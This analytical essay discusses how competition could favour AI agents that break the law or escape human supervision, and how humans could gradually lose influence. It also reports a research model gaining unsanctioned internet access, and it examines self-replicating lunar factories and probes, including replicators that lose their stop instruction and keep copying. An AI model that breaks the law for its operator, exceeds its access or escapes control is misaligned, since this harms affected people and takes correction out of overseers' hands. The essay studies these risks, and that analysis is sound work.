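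Both sides can find support in this experiment. Competition produced wrong answers that nobody wanted, as Hendrycks would expect. But a simple fine produced accurate agents, which fits Boudry and Friederich's view that the people who set the rules can steer selection. The researchers controlled all the copying, so the experiment does not show what feral AIs would do.

Boudry and Friederich add that flying and nuclear power became safer while companies competed. Passengers avoid airlines with poor safety records, and regulators and courts punish carelessness. These pressures work less well when the customer benefits from the harm. A company whose AI quietly broke the law to save it money might not want to replace it.

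### Machines that keep their goals

Assadi suggests another way to resist selection. Machines need not age or die, they can correct errors in their stored goals, and their operators could restore an earlier version if the goals drifted. If such machines did most of the work, made the important decisions and enforced the laws, a civilisation could keep its values indefinitely. Assadi would count this as humanity choosing its future if some group of humans, possibly a very small one, had chosen the goals.

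Fixed goals prevent change within one line of copies, but they don't prevent competition between different lines. If one company's AIs never break the law and another's do so whenever that benefits the company, perfect copying preserves the difference, and the lawbreakers can still outgrow their rivals. The same would apply to settlers spreading through space. Fixed goals therefore help most when a single authority already enforces the rules everywhere, because they make a world government more durable but do not replace it.

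### Losing influence without a revolt

People could lose control even if every AI did exactly as it was told. This differs from Karnofsky's scenario, in which a population of AI copies revolts. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on close human supervision to lose business to faster ones, and governments that rely on human officials to fall behind other states. Managers and politicians who resisted would lose their positions to others who did not.

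The loss of work would then weaken people's other sources of influence. Rulers need soldiers and police, who can refuse orders, but automated forces would remove that check. Governments funded by oil already depend less on their citizens, which is a precedent for governments funded by AI profits. Culture has also depended on people until now, because ideas that badly harmed the communities that held them tended to disappear with those communities. Ideas that AIs passed to one another would not be limited in this way.

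Attempts to protect people in one area could leave them weaker in another. If the state replaced lost wages with payments, as it does for Moravec's pensioners, it would gain economic power over its citizens.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by contrast, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, because organisations and laws change slowly even when the technology improves fast. People would increasingly work on specifying tasks for AI and supervising it. Companies would have a commercial reason to keep control, since poorly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be worth using. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that companies in many industries, including American meatpacking and steamboat travel, have competed by cutting safety. Regulation ended that competition by making companies bear the cost of the harm.

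The disagreement is largely about whether supervising AIs saves more money than it costs. Suppose it costs 20 dollars to check an AI's decision, and one unchecked decision in a hundred causes 5,000 dollars of damage. Checking prevents 50 dollars of damage per decision on average, so competition favours companies that check. If a better AI makes such a mistake only once in a thousand decisions, checking prevents only 5 dollars of damage, and competition favours companies that stop checking. A law that made companies pay 50,000 dollars for each mistake would make checking worthwhile again.

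Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore probably right about AI that often fails, which includes today's freelance agents. Their argument is weaker for reliable AI, because no company loses money when humans gradually lose influence. Regulators could still require supervision, but they would have to want it for its own sake and resist pressure from companies that found it expensive. AI's slow effect on employment so far supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the timing more than their view of the outcome.

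### Choosing targets in Iran

Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, though the pressure to act quickly is greatest in war. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the American company Palantir, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Ten teams sharing the checking would each have had about 14 minutes per target. More teams would have allowed more time, but commanders who want speed have a reason to keep checks short.

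One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek reports that US officials blamed outdated intelligence, over-reliance on AI and a failure to heed warnings, and that the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

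If officials ignored warnings, they were at least partly to blame, and better software might not have saved the children. But a person who approves a target after a few minutes with outdated information has less control than the phrase "final decision" suggests. The case is weak evidence that refusing AI means defeat, because the United States would have had far stronger air forces than Iran even without Maven. It does suggest that a state may automate part of its targeting simply to strike faster, even when its enemy poses little threat of conquest.

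### Promises to pause

Anthropic's policy from 2023 was to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The Center for AI Safety, where Hendrycks works, organised a statement in November that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers cited the February decision, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

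The case against one company pausing alone resembles Moravec's case against a national halt. A company that stops loses revenue and influence while less careful rivals continue. But how much it loses depends on the length of the pause and the size of its lead. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It still released new models in November. A company can evidently survive an eleven-day pause, but a year-long one would be much harder to survive.

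Anthropic's decision shows that a company can easily withdraw a promise that binds only itself. Nobody knows what would have happened if Anthropic had kept the promise and had to act on it, so we can't conclude that doing so would have ruined the company.

### Restraints that have held

Countries have sometimes given up useful technologies together. Assadi cites the successful campaign against ozone-damaging CFCs and the similar rules on human cloning in very different countries. Neither is a strong test of Moravec's claim, because manufacturers could replace CFCs with other chemicals, and cloning people would give an army or a company little advantage for decades, if ever.

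Nuclear weapons are a better test because they offer an obvious military advantage. The International Atomic Energy Agency helps countries with civilian nuclear power and withholds that help from those it believes are building weapons. Hendrycks credits international cooperation with stopping several countries from getting the bomb. Only nine states have it, and most of the others have kept their independence for decades without it. Many of them, however, rely on a nuclear-armed ally's weapons for protection. Inspectors can also look for the large plants that produce nuclear material. Training advanced AI requires large data centres, which are hard to hide too, but inspectors would also have to find out what the software inside was doing.

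Agreements on AI are newer and weaker. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Auditors could help with one of Assadi's obstacles to coordination by showing companies whether rivals are keeping their promises. They would help less with binding a company's future decisions, since the commitments are voluntary. All six companies are American, so the agreement does not cover their Chinese competitors.

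## NASA's self-replicating lunar factory

Moravec's forecast for space depends on robot factories that build more robot factories. Nobody has yet built a factory that can copy itself. The most detailed early design came from a ten-week summer study that NASA ran in 1980 with the American Society for Engineering Education.

### How a machine can copy itself

An old objection holds that a machine could never copy itself, because it would need a complete description of itself. That description would be part of the machine, so it would have to include a description of the description, and so on for ever. John von Neumann found a way round this in lectures in the late 1940s. His machine has four parts:

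- a constructor, which builds whatever a set of instructions describes
- a copier, which duplicates instructions without acting on them
- a controller, which runs the constructor and the copier in the right order
- a stored description of the constructor, the copier and the controller

The constructor follows the description to build a new constructor, copier and controller. The copier then duplicates the description, and the controller puts the duplicate into the new machine. The description doesn't need to contain a description of itself, because the machine uses it both as instructions and as an object to copy. Living cells use DNA similarly, though von Neumann gave his lectures before anyone knew DNA's structure. Copying errors in the description would pass to later machines, so the machines could in principle evolve.

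*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath 1982), the report of the NASA study, describes the physical version of von Neumann's self-replicating machine as a robot in a "sea" of spare parts. The robot picks up a part, checks whether its instruction tape calls for it and throws it back if not. Von Neumann also designed an abstract version on a grid of cells, which he could analyse with mathematical rigour. In 1995 Renato Nobili and Umberto Pesavento published the first full computer version, with slightly different rules. The machine occupied 6,329 cells and its description occupied 145,315.

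Self-copying is therefore logically possible. But von Neumann's robot found its parts ready-made, while a factory on the Moon would have to make them from lunar soil.

### The 100-tonne seed

The NASA team designed a 100-tonne "seed" factory, which it considered a plausible load for future rockets. After landing, the seed would take a working year to unpack into a disc 120 metres across. Mining robots resembling front loaders would dig soil from a ring-shaped pit around the factory and refill the pit with waste. Paving robots would melt soil with focused sunlight to make a floor of basalt slabs.

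Inside the factory, chemical plants would separate the minerals and extract metals and other materials, partly with hydrofluoric acid. Other machines would cast most parts in plaster moulds, finish them with lasers and make thin sheets from aluminium vapour. Assembly robots would fit the parts together, and mobile robots would install the new machines at the factory's edge.

| Part of the seed | Estimated mass in tonnes |
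|---|---|
| Chemical plants | 15.3–76.4 |
| Solar panels overhead | 22 |
| Five paving robots | 12 |
| Assembly and repair robots, warehouse, transport | 6.1–7.2 |
| Mining robots | 4.4 |
| Casting and laser machinery | 0.1–20.4 |
| Central computer | 2.2 |
| Navigation beacons | 1 |
| Total | 63–146 |

The power estimate was even less certain, at 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts, with 1.7 as the working figure. The masses add up to the published total only if the microchip plant is left out. The same table lists that plant at 3 tonnes, but *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, an appendix to the study, gives its mass as 7 tonnes. The team allowed 272 billion bits of computer memory to describe the whole system. That is 34 gigabytes, which now fits on a cheap memory card.

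Each factory would build a copy of itself in one working year, which is listed as two calendar years in the team's growth table, presumably because solar panels produce nothing during the two-week lunar night. Freitas and Gilbreath report that annual output could reach a million tonnes in ten years and four billion tonnes, roughly the industrial output of all humanity, in eighteen. Those are working years, so the calendar times are 20 and 36 years.

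The forecast also assumes that all existing factories work together on each new one. If *N* factories cooperate, they finish the next copy in 1/*N* of a working year, so their number grows by a factor of about 2.72 each working year instead of 2. If each factory built only its own copy, output after 20 calendar years would be 51,200 tonnes a year instead of a million.

None of these figures allows for wear. The NASA seed would build half a copy per calendar year, so if all the factories cooperated fully and none wore out, their number would double every 1.4 years. If half of them wore out each year, their number would not grow. Lunar dust is sharp and gets into joints and seals, so nobody can safely assume a long working life.

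### Why the last few percent matter

Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had estimated that factories could achieve 90 to 96 percent closure, but those factories would have made other products, not copies of themselves. Engineers called the parts that would still have to come from Earth "vitamins".

Suppose that the 100-tonne seed achieves 96 percent. Each copy then needs 4 tonnes from Earth. Ten doublings turn one factory into 1,024, of which 1,023 are copies, so the imports come to

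1,023 × 4 = 4,092 tonnes

Half of that is for the tenth doubling alone. With local production, each imported tonne still supports 25 tonnes of growth, but that ratio is fixed, so once imports limit growth, the lunar industry can expand only as fast as launches from Earth do. At 99.9 percent closure, the same ten doublings would need only 102 tonnes of imports.

One obstacle to full closure is that some elements are rare in lunar soil. The team calculated how much soil a factory would have to process for each kilogram of itself:

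soil needed = (element's share of the factory) / (0.93 × element's share of the soil)

If 93 percent of each element could be extracted from the soil, a factory that was 1 percent copper would need about 750 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory, because copper makes up only 14.4 parts per million of the soil in the Moon's dark plains. Aluminium makes up 6.8 percent, so a factory that was half aluminium would need about 8 kilograms. The NASA design therefore uses aluminium wire. A factory with the same mix of 84 elements as American industry would need 2,984 kilograms of soil per kilogram, while the team's 18-element design would need 45. In every case the team calculated, 14 kilograms of soil or less provided over 90 percent of the material, so most of the digging would be for the last few percent.

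The other obstacle is that machines for making parts have parts of their own. If making each kind of part requires machinery with *m* new kinds of part on average, the full list grows by a factor of

1 + *m* + *m*² + *m*³ + ... = 1 / (1 − *m*)

This is finite only if *m* is below 1. A factory that starts with 1,000 kinds of part ends up with 2,000 if *m* is 0.5 and 10,000 if *m* is 0.9.

The team guessed that the seed would contain about a million parts of roughly 1,000 kinds, so its casting robot would have to shape a mould every 30 seconds for a year. According to *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, a rigorous proof that the factory could make every part would have taken tens of thousands of hours. The team argued instead that its methods could make the common types of part, such as bolts, shafts and springs, so it did not demonstrate full closure even in theory.

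### Chips and precise gears

Computer chips are the hardest parts to make on the Moon because they require enormous machinery, extremely pure materials and dust-free rooms. The Dutch company ASML's most advanced machine for printing circuits onto silicon weighs about 150 tonnes, more than the whole NASA seed. Older kinds of chip need lighter equipment but do less computing for the same power. Since chips weigh so little, importing them makes sense until there are very many factories.

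Bearings and gears present a milder version of the problem, because they have to fit together very precisely. Their supply could limit robot production even on Earth. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that the current supply of high-precision reducers, the gearboxes in robots' joints, is enough for about 500,000 humanoid robots a year. That is around 30 times current output, but a fast-growing robot industry would soon reach the limit.

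### Starting with 12 tonnes

A lunar industry might not need to start with a complete factory. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) proposes landing 7.7 tonnes of equipment first, including excavators, chemical plants, 3D printers and three humanoid robots controlled by people on Earth. These machines could not copy themselves, but they would build a cruder next generation, which would be 2.5 times as heavy because the first lunar alloys would be poor. Each later generation would be more advanced.

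Earth would at first supply complete electronics units and later only the chips. By the sixth generation, the equipment on the Moon would make everything it needed. In the slower version of the plan, Earth would send 12 tonnes over about 20 years, and the Moon would end up with 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 robots. In the faster version, Earth would send 41 tonnes, and the Moon could end up with as much as 40,000 tonnes of equipment and 100,000 robots.

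Metzger and colleagues estimate that four kilograms must reach Earth orbit for each one that lands near a lunar pole. Launching enough to land 12 tonnes would cost about half a billion dollars at 10,000 dollars per kilogram to orbit. The 4,092 tonnes in the example above would cost 164 billion dollars, or 25 to 39 billion at the prices SpaceX advertised in 2012. These sums exclude the costs of developing the machines and paying people to operate them, which could easily be larger than the launch costs for 12 tonnes.

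The plan comes from a simple spreadsheet model whose results depend heavily on printer speed. Metzger and colleagues assume 0.5 kilograms an hour, although commercial printers of the time managed 0.10 to 0.15. At those speeds a generation could take ten years instead of two. They suggest printing moulds and casting parts in them, which would be faster. They also expect that, after another couple of decades of progress, robots will build chip-making machines on the Moon as easily as people build them on Earth. That is the most doubtful step, since very few companies can build such machines.

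*Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* recommends starting the industry beside a crewed outpost, and estimates that the two together would cost less than 30 percent of the civil space budgets of the countries that run the International Space Station. The crew could repair machines that remote operators could not, at least until the robots improved.

### Motors and vacuum tubes

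Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Ottawa, is trying to make the difficult parts from a short list of lunar materials. He started with motors and electronics because diggers, lathes and printers all need them. He argues in *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?* that 3D printing could lead to a universal constructor, a machine that can make any product, including itself, from suitable materials and instructions.

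His group has made some progress with motors. In *Experiments in 3D Printing Electric Motors*, Ellery, Elaskri and colleagues report printing the parts of a motor separately and assembling them by hand. Carleton University also lists two papers from 2024 on extracting aluminium from simulated lunar soil.

Electronics are further off. Ellery said in *Self-Replicating 3D Printers Could Build Moon Bases, Fight Global Warming* that making modern solid-state electronics on the Moon would be "virtually impossible". He proposed vacuum tubes instead, which need little more than nickel, tungsten, glass and a metal alloy. According to the British Interplanetary Society's *Extraterrestrial 3D Printing & In-Situ Utilisation To Sidestep Launch Costs*, his group had yet to determine whether the tubes could be printed.

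Vacuum tubes could control simple machines, but they are far too bulky for modern AI. The American computer ENIAC, completed in 1945, had about 18,000 of them, weighed 27 tonnes and did 5,000 additions a second, while a phone does billions. A factory that made its own tubes would still have to import chips for any robot that needed to see and plan well.

Other equipment has reached the testing stage. Metzger and colleagues describe field tests of lunar excavators, and of machines that make oxygen from soil, on the Hawaiian volcano Mauna Kea in 2008 and 2010. NASA's MOXIE experiment later made 122 grams of oxygen from Martian air. These are useful pieces of a factory, but each does one job, and people on Earth made all their parts. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, calls self-replication a "near-term capability". That looks optimistic, because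 people still assemble the technology's motors by hand.

### How quickly robot industry could double

On Earth, a robot factory could buy whatever it couldn't make, so robot industry could start growing there long before any factory achieved closure. The table compares estimates for Earth and the Moon. Only the first row describes real production, and the last three come from designs or models.

| Case | Doubling time |
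|---|---|
| Robot production on Earth, average across types (Epoch AI) | about 3 years |
| NASA seed, each factory copying itself | 2 years |
| NASA seed, all factories cooperating | 1.4 years |
| Lunar industry after full closure (Metzger and colleagues) | about 7.6 months |

The last figure follows from assuming that energy use triples every year. At that rate, the lunar industry would start with a hundred-thousandth of the energy use of the United States and overtake it in 11 years. All four imply slower growth than the monthly doubling that Hanson imagined for ems.

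*The industrial explosion*, a 2025 essay from the research group Forethought, considers how growth might accelerate as robots build more and better robots. It estimates that the number of robots would double one to five times before their growth rate doubled. If the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, the first three doublings take 3 years, the next three take 1.5 and the next three take 0.75. The total never exceeds 6 years, however many doublings follow. The limit would be 2 years if the growth rate doubled after every doubling in the number of robots, and 10 years if it doubled after every five.

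An infinite number of robots is impossible, so something must stop the acceleration. One reader of the essay pointed to the energy a solar-powered factory needs to copy itself. Solar panels on Earth typically take around a year to generate as much energy as it took to make them. If all of that energy went into making more panels, their number would double about every eight months. Better panels would shorten this, and factories could draw on other power stations at first, but clever robots alone would not be nearly enough to make factories double every few weeks.

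Energy also limits how fast the NASA seed could copy itself. Running at 1.7 megawatts for a working year, it would use about 150 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of new factory. To copy itself in a month, it would need either twelve times the power or methods that used a twelfth of the energy.

### What companies plan for the Moon

SpaceX has announced the most ambitious plans for lunar industry, which Ivliev (2026) summarises in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*. In March 2026 SpaceX, Tesla and xAI announced Terafab, a chip factory in Texas that would send about 80 percent of its output into orbit. In June SpaceX unveiled a satellite that would provide an average of 120 kilowatts of computing. The company's long-term plans include making solar panels and radiators on the Moon and launching AI satellites from there with an electromagnetic track.

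The stated scale is 500 to 1,000 terawatts of satellites a year. Even 500 terawatts is about 25 times as much power as people now use, and would take about four billion of the June satellites a year. Ivliev describes these targets as commercial ambitions, not validated engineering. The plan for the Moon also covers panels and radiators, but the chips would presumably come from Texas, so it resembles a factory that depends on parts from Earth. Google, Amazon and Blue Origin have announced projects for computing in orbit, which would not need lunar factories. In these announcements, no company has committed to building a factory that can copy itself.

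### From the Moon to the asteroids

Moravec placed his factories in the asteroids, where there is far more material than people could ever mine on Earth. Metzger and colleagues proposed sending the lunar industry's fifth generation of products to the asteroid belt. Six ships would carry 72 tonnes of equipment, using about 1,400 tonnes of propellant made on the Moon.

The machines would then need to be more independent. People on Earth could control most of the work on the Moon, but a signal takes about 30 to 60 minutes to travel to Ceres, the largest object in the asteroid belt, and back. A human operator could still set goals and approve designs, but couldn't catch a dropped part or stop a jammed drill in time.

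### What greater intelligence would change

Better AI would help most with control and design. It could run the factory, diagnose faults and replace the growing number of remote operators that Metzger and colleagues expect to need. AI agents could also draw up the parts list that the 1980 team didn't have time to make, then redesign the factory to use fewer kinds of part and fewer rare elements. Agents already complete some paid design work, so this part of Moravec's forecast looks much more plausible than it did in 1980.

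Intelligence would help less with the physical limits. Copper would still be rare in lunar soil, and each tonne of metal would still take energy to extract. AI could design a bearing to survive the dust, but somebody would have to run it on the Moon for years to be sure it lasted. Someone would also have to pay for the first factory, which would sell little while it used its output to grow.

Chips fall between these two groups of problems. AI might invent a much simpler way to make them, but more intelligent robots also need more computing and so more chips, which are the hardest part to make off Earth.

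As long as they needed chips from Earth, suppliers could halt the factories' growth by refusing to send any, whatever the machines' goals were. Moravec's 1994 story, in which space laboratories carry on after their parent companies fail, therefore requires nearly complete closure as well as clever machines. Engineers who achieved full closure to save on launches would also give up this means of control.

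## Self-replicating probes and the time needed to cross the galaxy

A factory that could copy itself on the Moon without supplies from Earth might also do so near another star. How quickly such machines could fill the galaxy depends mainly on how fast they travel and how long they take to build each copy. Astronomers studied this question in the 1970s and 1980s while trying to explain why there are no aliens here.

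### Hart's colonists and Tipler's probes

*An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth* (Hart, 1975) starts from the observation that there are no intelligent beings from space on Earth now, which Hart called Fact A. To judge whether such beings would have had time to arrive, he asked how long humans would take to settle the galaxy if they were the first to do so. He supposed that they would send ships to the 100 nearest stars, all within 20 light years (a light year is about 9.5 trillion kilometres), and that each colony would later send ships of its own. Travelling at a tenth of the speed of light without pauses, settlers would cross most of the galaxy in 650,000 years. If each colony waited about as long as a voyage lasted before sending ships, the time would roughly double.

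Hart thought the amount of fuel needed was manageable. Fusing hydrogen into helium turns 0.7 percent of its mass into energy. If a third of that energy went into the ship's motion, each kilogram of ship would need 2.14 kilograms of fuel to reach a tenth of light speed, making 3.14 kilograms in all. The ship must also carry fuel for slowing down, so this factor applies twice, and the starting mass must be 3.14 × 3.14, or about 9.9, times the final mass.

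He concluded that any civilisation that had set out more than two million years ago would be here by now. The galaxy is about 5,000 times older than that, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if the first space travellers had started so recently. He also rejected the idea that aliens prefer to stay at home, because every species would have to keep that preference throughout its history. Having ruled out these explanations, he concluded that humans are probably first.

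Tipler (1980), in *Extraterrestrial intelligent beings do not exist*, replaced the colonists with von Neumann probes, which would mine asteroids for the material to copy themselves. Their makers would pay for only the first probe. Tipler's later restatement, *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007), says that a probe with present-day rockets would reach the nearest star in 40,000 years and that its descendants would fill the galaxy in 100 million years. These figures are inconsistent, because a straight flight across the galaxy at that speed would take about 940 million years. Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe* reports that the original paper gave less than 300 million years, a time that would require a speed of about 100 kilometres a second. Even 940 million years is less than a tenth of the galaxy's age.

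The radio astronomer Frank Drake doubted that anyone would pay for interstellar probes. In *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, a set of letters published in Physics Today in 1982, he calculated that launching one probe at a tenth of light speed would take as much energy as the United States produced in 100 years. Slower probes would need less energy, but their makers would wait perhaps 100,000 years for results. Tipler replied that a slow probe would cost 3 to 30 billion dollars. A fast one would cost 100 trillion dollars, which he expected to fall to 100 billion within 400 years as fuel became cheaper. His estimates treat fuel as nearly the whole cost, so they leave out the cost of inventing a machine that can copy itself.

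### Working out the crossing time

A line of probes that stops to build copies on the way needs

crossing time = distance / speed + number of stops × pause at each stop

The galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so a probe moving at a tenth of light speed would need 1 million years of travel to cross it. If probes stopped every 10 light years and spent 500 years at each stop building copies, the 10,000 stops would add 5 million years, for a total of 6 million. Robert Freitas, co-editor of NASA's lunar factory report, designed a probe in 1980 that would also pause for 500 years, mostly to collect fuel.

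The table changes one input at a time. All times are in millions of years.

| Change | Travel | Building | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Twice the speed | 0.5 | 5 | 5.5 |
| A tenth of the speed | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Pauses of 50 years | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Pauses of 5,000 years | 1 | 50 | 51 |
| A stop every 20 light years | 1 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Speed of 30 kilometres a second | 1,000 | 5 | 1,005 |

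In the basic case, the pause matters most because each probe spends 500 years building and only 100 flying, so better engines would help little. The Independent reports an example from Tipler in which probes fly at 90 percent of light speed but take a century to copy themselves. They would spread at only about a twenty-fifth of light speed and take 3 million years to explore the galaxy. For very slow probes, such as those in the last row, flight speed matters most.

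All of these times are far shorter than the galaxy's age of more than 10 billion years. The basic crossing would take that long only if each pause lasted about a million years. A shortage of probes would not slow the crossing much either. If each probe built two more and then stopped, 38 generations would produce more probes than the galaxy's roughly 250 billion stars, and the crossing involves 10,000 generations. Even if many probes failed, the rest could replace them, as long as each probe had more than one working successor on average.

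### Sagan and Newman on slow expansion

Carl Sagan and William Newman thought that Hart's settlers would spread much more slowly than their ships could fly. *Galactic Civilizations* (Newman and Sagan, 1978) treats settlement as a kind of diffusion, in which people leave crowded places for emptier ones. It includes one model with no population growth and another in which colonies grow until they reach a limit set by their environment. In such models, the frontier can move slowly however fast the ships are, because a new colony has little reason to send people on until it fills up.

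Slower population growth lengthens the stop at each star. Suppose that 1,000 settlers arrive at a star and their descendants move on once there are 10 billion of them. At 1 percent growth a year, that takes about 1,600 years, so 10,000 stops add 16 million years to the crossing. At 0.01 percent, the stops add 1.6 billion years, and at 0.001 percent they add 16 billion years, which is more than the age of the galaxy.

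Sagan and Newman, quoted in Centauri Dreams' *Stagnant Supercivilizations and Interstellar Travel* (2017), gave a reason to expect slow growth. Practically immortal people would have to control births more strictly than mortals do, and would have more to lose by leaving home. But a single colony that kept growing at 1 percent could fill the galaxy in under 20 million years. Nautilus' *Galactic Settlement and the Fermi Paradox* uses the term "monocultural fallacy" for the assumption that no member of any alien species would ever colonise.

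Other researchers found faster expansion even when population growth drove it. In a computer simulation by Eric Jones of Los Alamos, the frontier advanced at 6 percent of the ships' speed, according to *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (2019). If the ships travelled at a tenth of light speed, the frontier would cross the galaxy in about 17 million years.

Probes can spread without a planet first filling with people, so slow population growth is a much better reply to Hart's argument than to Tipler's.

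### The danger of unlimited copying

Sagan and Newman answered Tipler more directly in *The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1983), arguing that replicators would be so dangerous that no prudent civilisation would build them. As *Cosmological thinking* (2010) summarises the argument, one probe's descendants could turn the galaxy's entire mass into copies within 2 million years if their number kept growing exponentially.

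The galaxy's mass is roughly 10^42 kilograms, so self-replicating 500-tonne probes, starting from one, would match it after about 121 doublings. At 500 years each, those doublings would take about 60,000 years, less than light takes to cross the galaxy, so flight time would set the limit. In practice, much of that mass is unusable, because a probe built to mine asteroids can't consume stars, which hold most of the ordinary matter. A replicator that consumed only asteroids and planets would still harm anyone living on one.

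Designers could program the probes to stop after making a fixed number of copies at each star. But if every new probe had a one-in-a-trillion chance of losing that instruction, the chance that at least one of 250 billion probes would lose it is about 22 percent, and one is enough to start unlimited copying. Comparing their instructions with several stored versions would make such errors much rarer, but the probes would also have to detect and destroy any that went wrong. The physicist Gregory Benford, in another of the Physics Today letters, expected a careful society to keep its replicators within a few hundred parsecs of home, or roughly a thousand light years.

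Tipler answered that the fear of losing control applies equally to biological descendants, who will also change beyond recognition. That is true, but people can accept having very different descendants and still refuse to build something that might dismantle planets.

A better answer is that every civilisation would have to be prudent. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) points out that a single civilisation sending probes is enough. Sagan and Newman suggested that others might build machines to hunt the replicators, but a study by Duncan Forgan, cited in Kipping's *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026), found that such predators generally made little difference to the number of probes.

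*The Fermi Paradox Is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox* (2016) questions whether the machines could do what Tipler required, because they would have to follow orders for hundreds of millions of years without deviating or evolving. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants the probes to explore and report back, but less of an obstacle to their spread. Lines of probes that stopped copying themselves would die out, and lines that continued could replace them. Hendrycks expects the same kind of selection among AI agents on Earth.

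Sagan and Newman argue in one reply that expansion would be too slow to have reached Earth, but in another they treat it as fast enough to threaten the galaxy. Both replies can be right, since the first concerns growing populations and the second concerns machines, but in the second they accept Tipler's view that probes could cross the galaxy quickly. Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, judges that neither side clearly won the debate.

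### Landis's gaps

Geoffrey Landis proposed in 1998 that settlement might stop in some places and continue in others. He used percolation theory, which mathematicians developed to study how liquid moves through a porous material. In his model, ships have a maximum range, so each colony can reach only a few nearby stars, and some colonies never send out ships.

Suppose that stars are arranged like points on a cubic grid, each with six others within range. If fewer than about 31 percent of colonies send out ships, any expansion eventually ends because it is surrounded by colonies that send out none. Slightly above 31 percent, it can continue indefinitely but leaves large empty regions. Earth could be in one of them even if much of the galaxy is inhabited.

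The gaps shrink quickly as more colonies expand. If *p* is the share that send out ships, an empty star's six neighbours have all stopped with probability

(1 − *p*)^6

If each colony has a one in three chance of founding more colonies, the chance of a gap at any given star is about 9 percent, not counting larger gaps. That falls to one in a million if the chance of founding more colonies is 90 percent, and to one in a trillion if it is 99 percent, which would leave less than one such gap among 250 billion stars. Machines designed to keep copying themselves would presumably be nearer 99 percent than one in three. But the formula assumes that each colony stops independently. Copies of one design could share a fault that stopped them all, which would make the gaps much larger.

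Later work has also challenged the gaps in Landis's original model. Centauri Dreams describes a simulation by Thomas Hair and Andrew Hedman that did not support his explanation. In their simulation, colonies also expand into the empty regions behind the frontier. Kipping adds that some proposed gaps depend on some planets being more habitable than others, and habitability should matter less to machines.

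### Taking Mercury apart

The crossing would be faster if probes did not stop at every star. In *Eternity in six hours* (2013), Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, propose launching a probe directly at each destination, including other galaxies. They assume that people will eventually be able to copy anything nature does and automate any task people can perform. Both assumptions go far beyond current technology.

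The launches need an enormous amount of energy, so machines would first surround the Sun with a swarm of solar collectors made from the planet Mercury. Each square metre at Mercury's distance receives about 9 kilowatts of sunlight. Armstrong and Sandberg start with one square kilometre of collectors. They assume that a third of the sunlight becomes useful energy, and that machines use a tenth of this energy to lift material into space, which takes about 9 megajoules per kilogram. Half of the material becomes collectors weighing 3.9 kilograms per square metre. On these figures, the first square kilometre could lift enough material in five years to build about 670 more.

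The new collectors then power further mining. Armstrong and Sandberg allow five years for processing each load and moving it into orbit. They calculate that Mercury would be gone after 31 years, with most of the mass leaving in the last four.

That would require the collecting area to double about every seven or eight months for more than three decades. This rate is similar to the fastest estimate for lunar industry, and the factories processing the metal would have to keep up. At the NASA seed's doubling time of two years, the same growth would take about 110 years. The extra time would make little difference to a project whose probes travel for millions of years.

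### Launching and stopping the probes

Electromagnetic guns would launch the probes, which therefore wouldn't have to carry fuel to accelerate. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that half of the energy supplied to the guns reaches the probes. Each probe carries a 30-gram replicator, including its AI and robot arms, and usually a rocket for slowing down. Faster probes need better rockets.

| Rocket for slowing down | Speed (share of light speed) | Mass at launch | Galaxies within reach | Probes needed | Time to collect the energy |
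|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 232 million | 30 minutes |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 1.5 billion | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 165 billion | 2.3 hours |
| None | 99% | 1 kg | 4.1 billion | 165 billion | 24 minutes |

In the fusion case, six hours of the swarm's output would launch a probe towards every galaxy it could reach, which gives the paper its title. Reaching even Andromeda, a large neighbouring galaxy 2.5 million light years away, would take 5 million years at half of light speed. The expansion of the universe carries more distant galaxies away, so slower probes can reach fewer of them. The expansion also slows a probe relative to the galaxies around it, but this would be enough to stop a probe without a rocket only at some very distant destinations.

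Dust could destroy a probe on the way. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that it can survive an impact with the energy of a grenade, about 800 kilojoules. At 99 percent of light speed, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram would exceed that. The number of probes needed for one to arrive is

*R* = e^(*d* · *A* · *ρ*)

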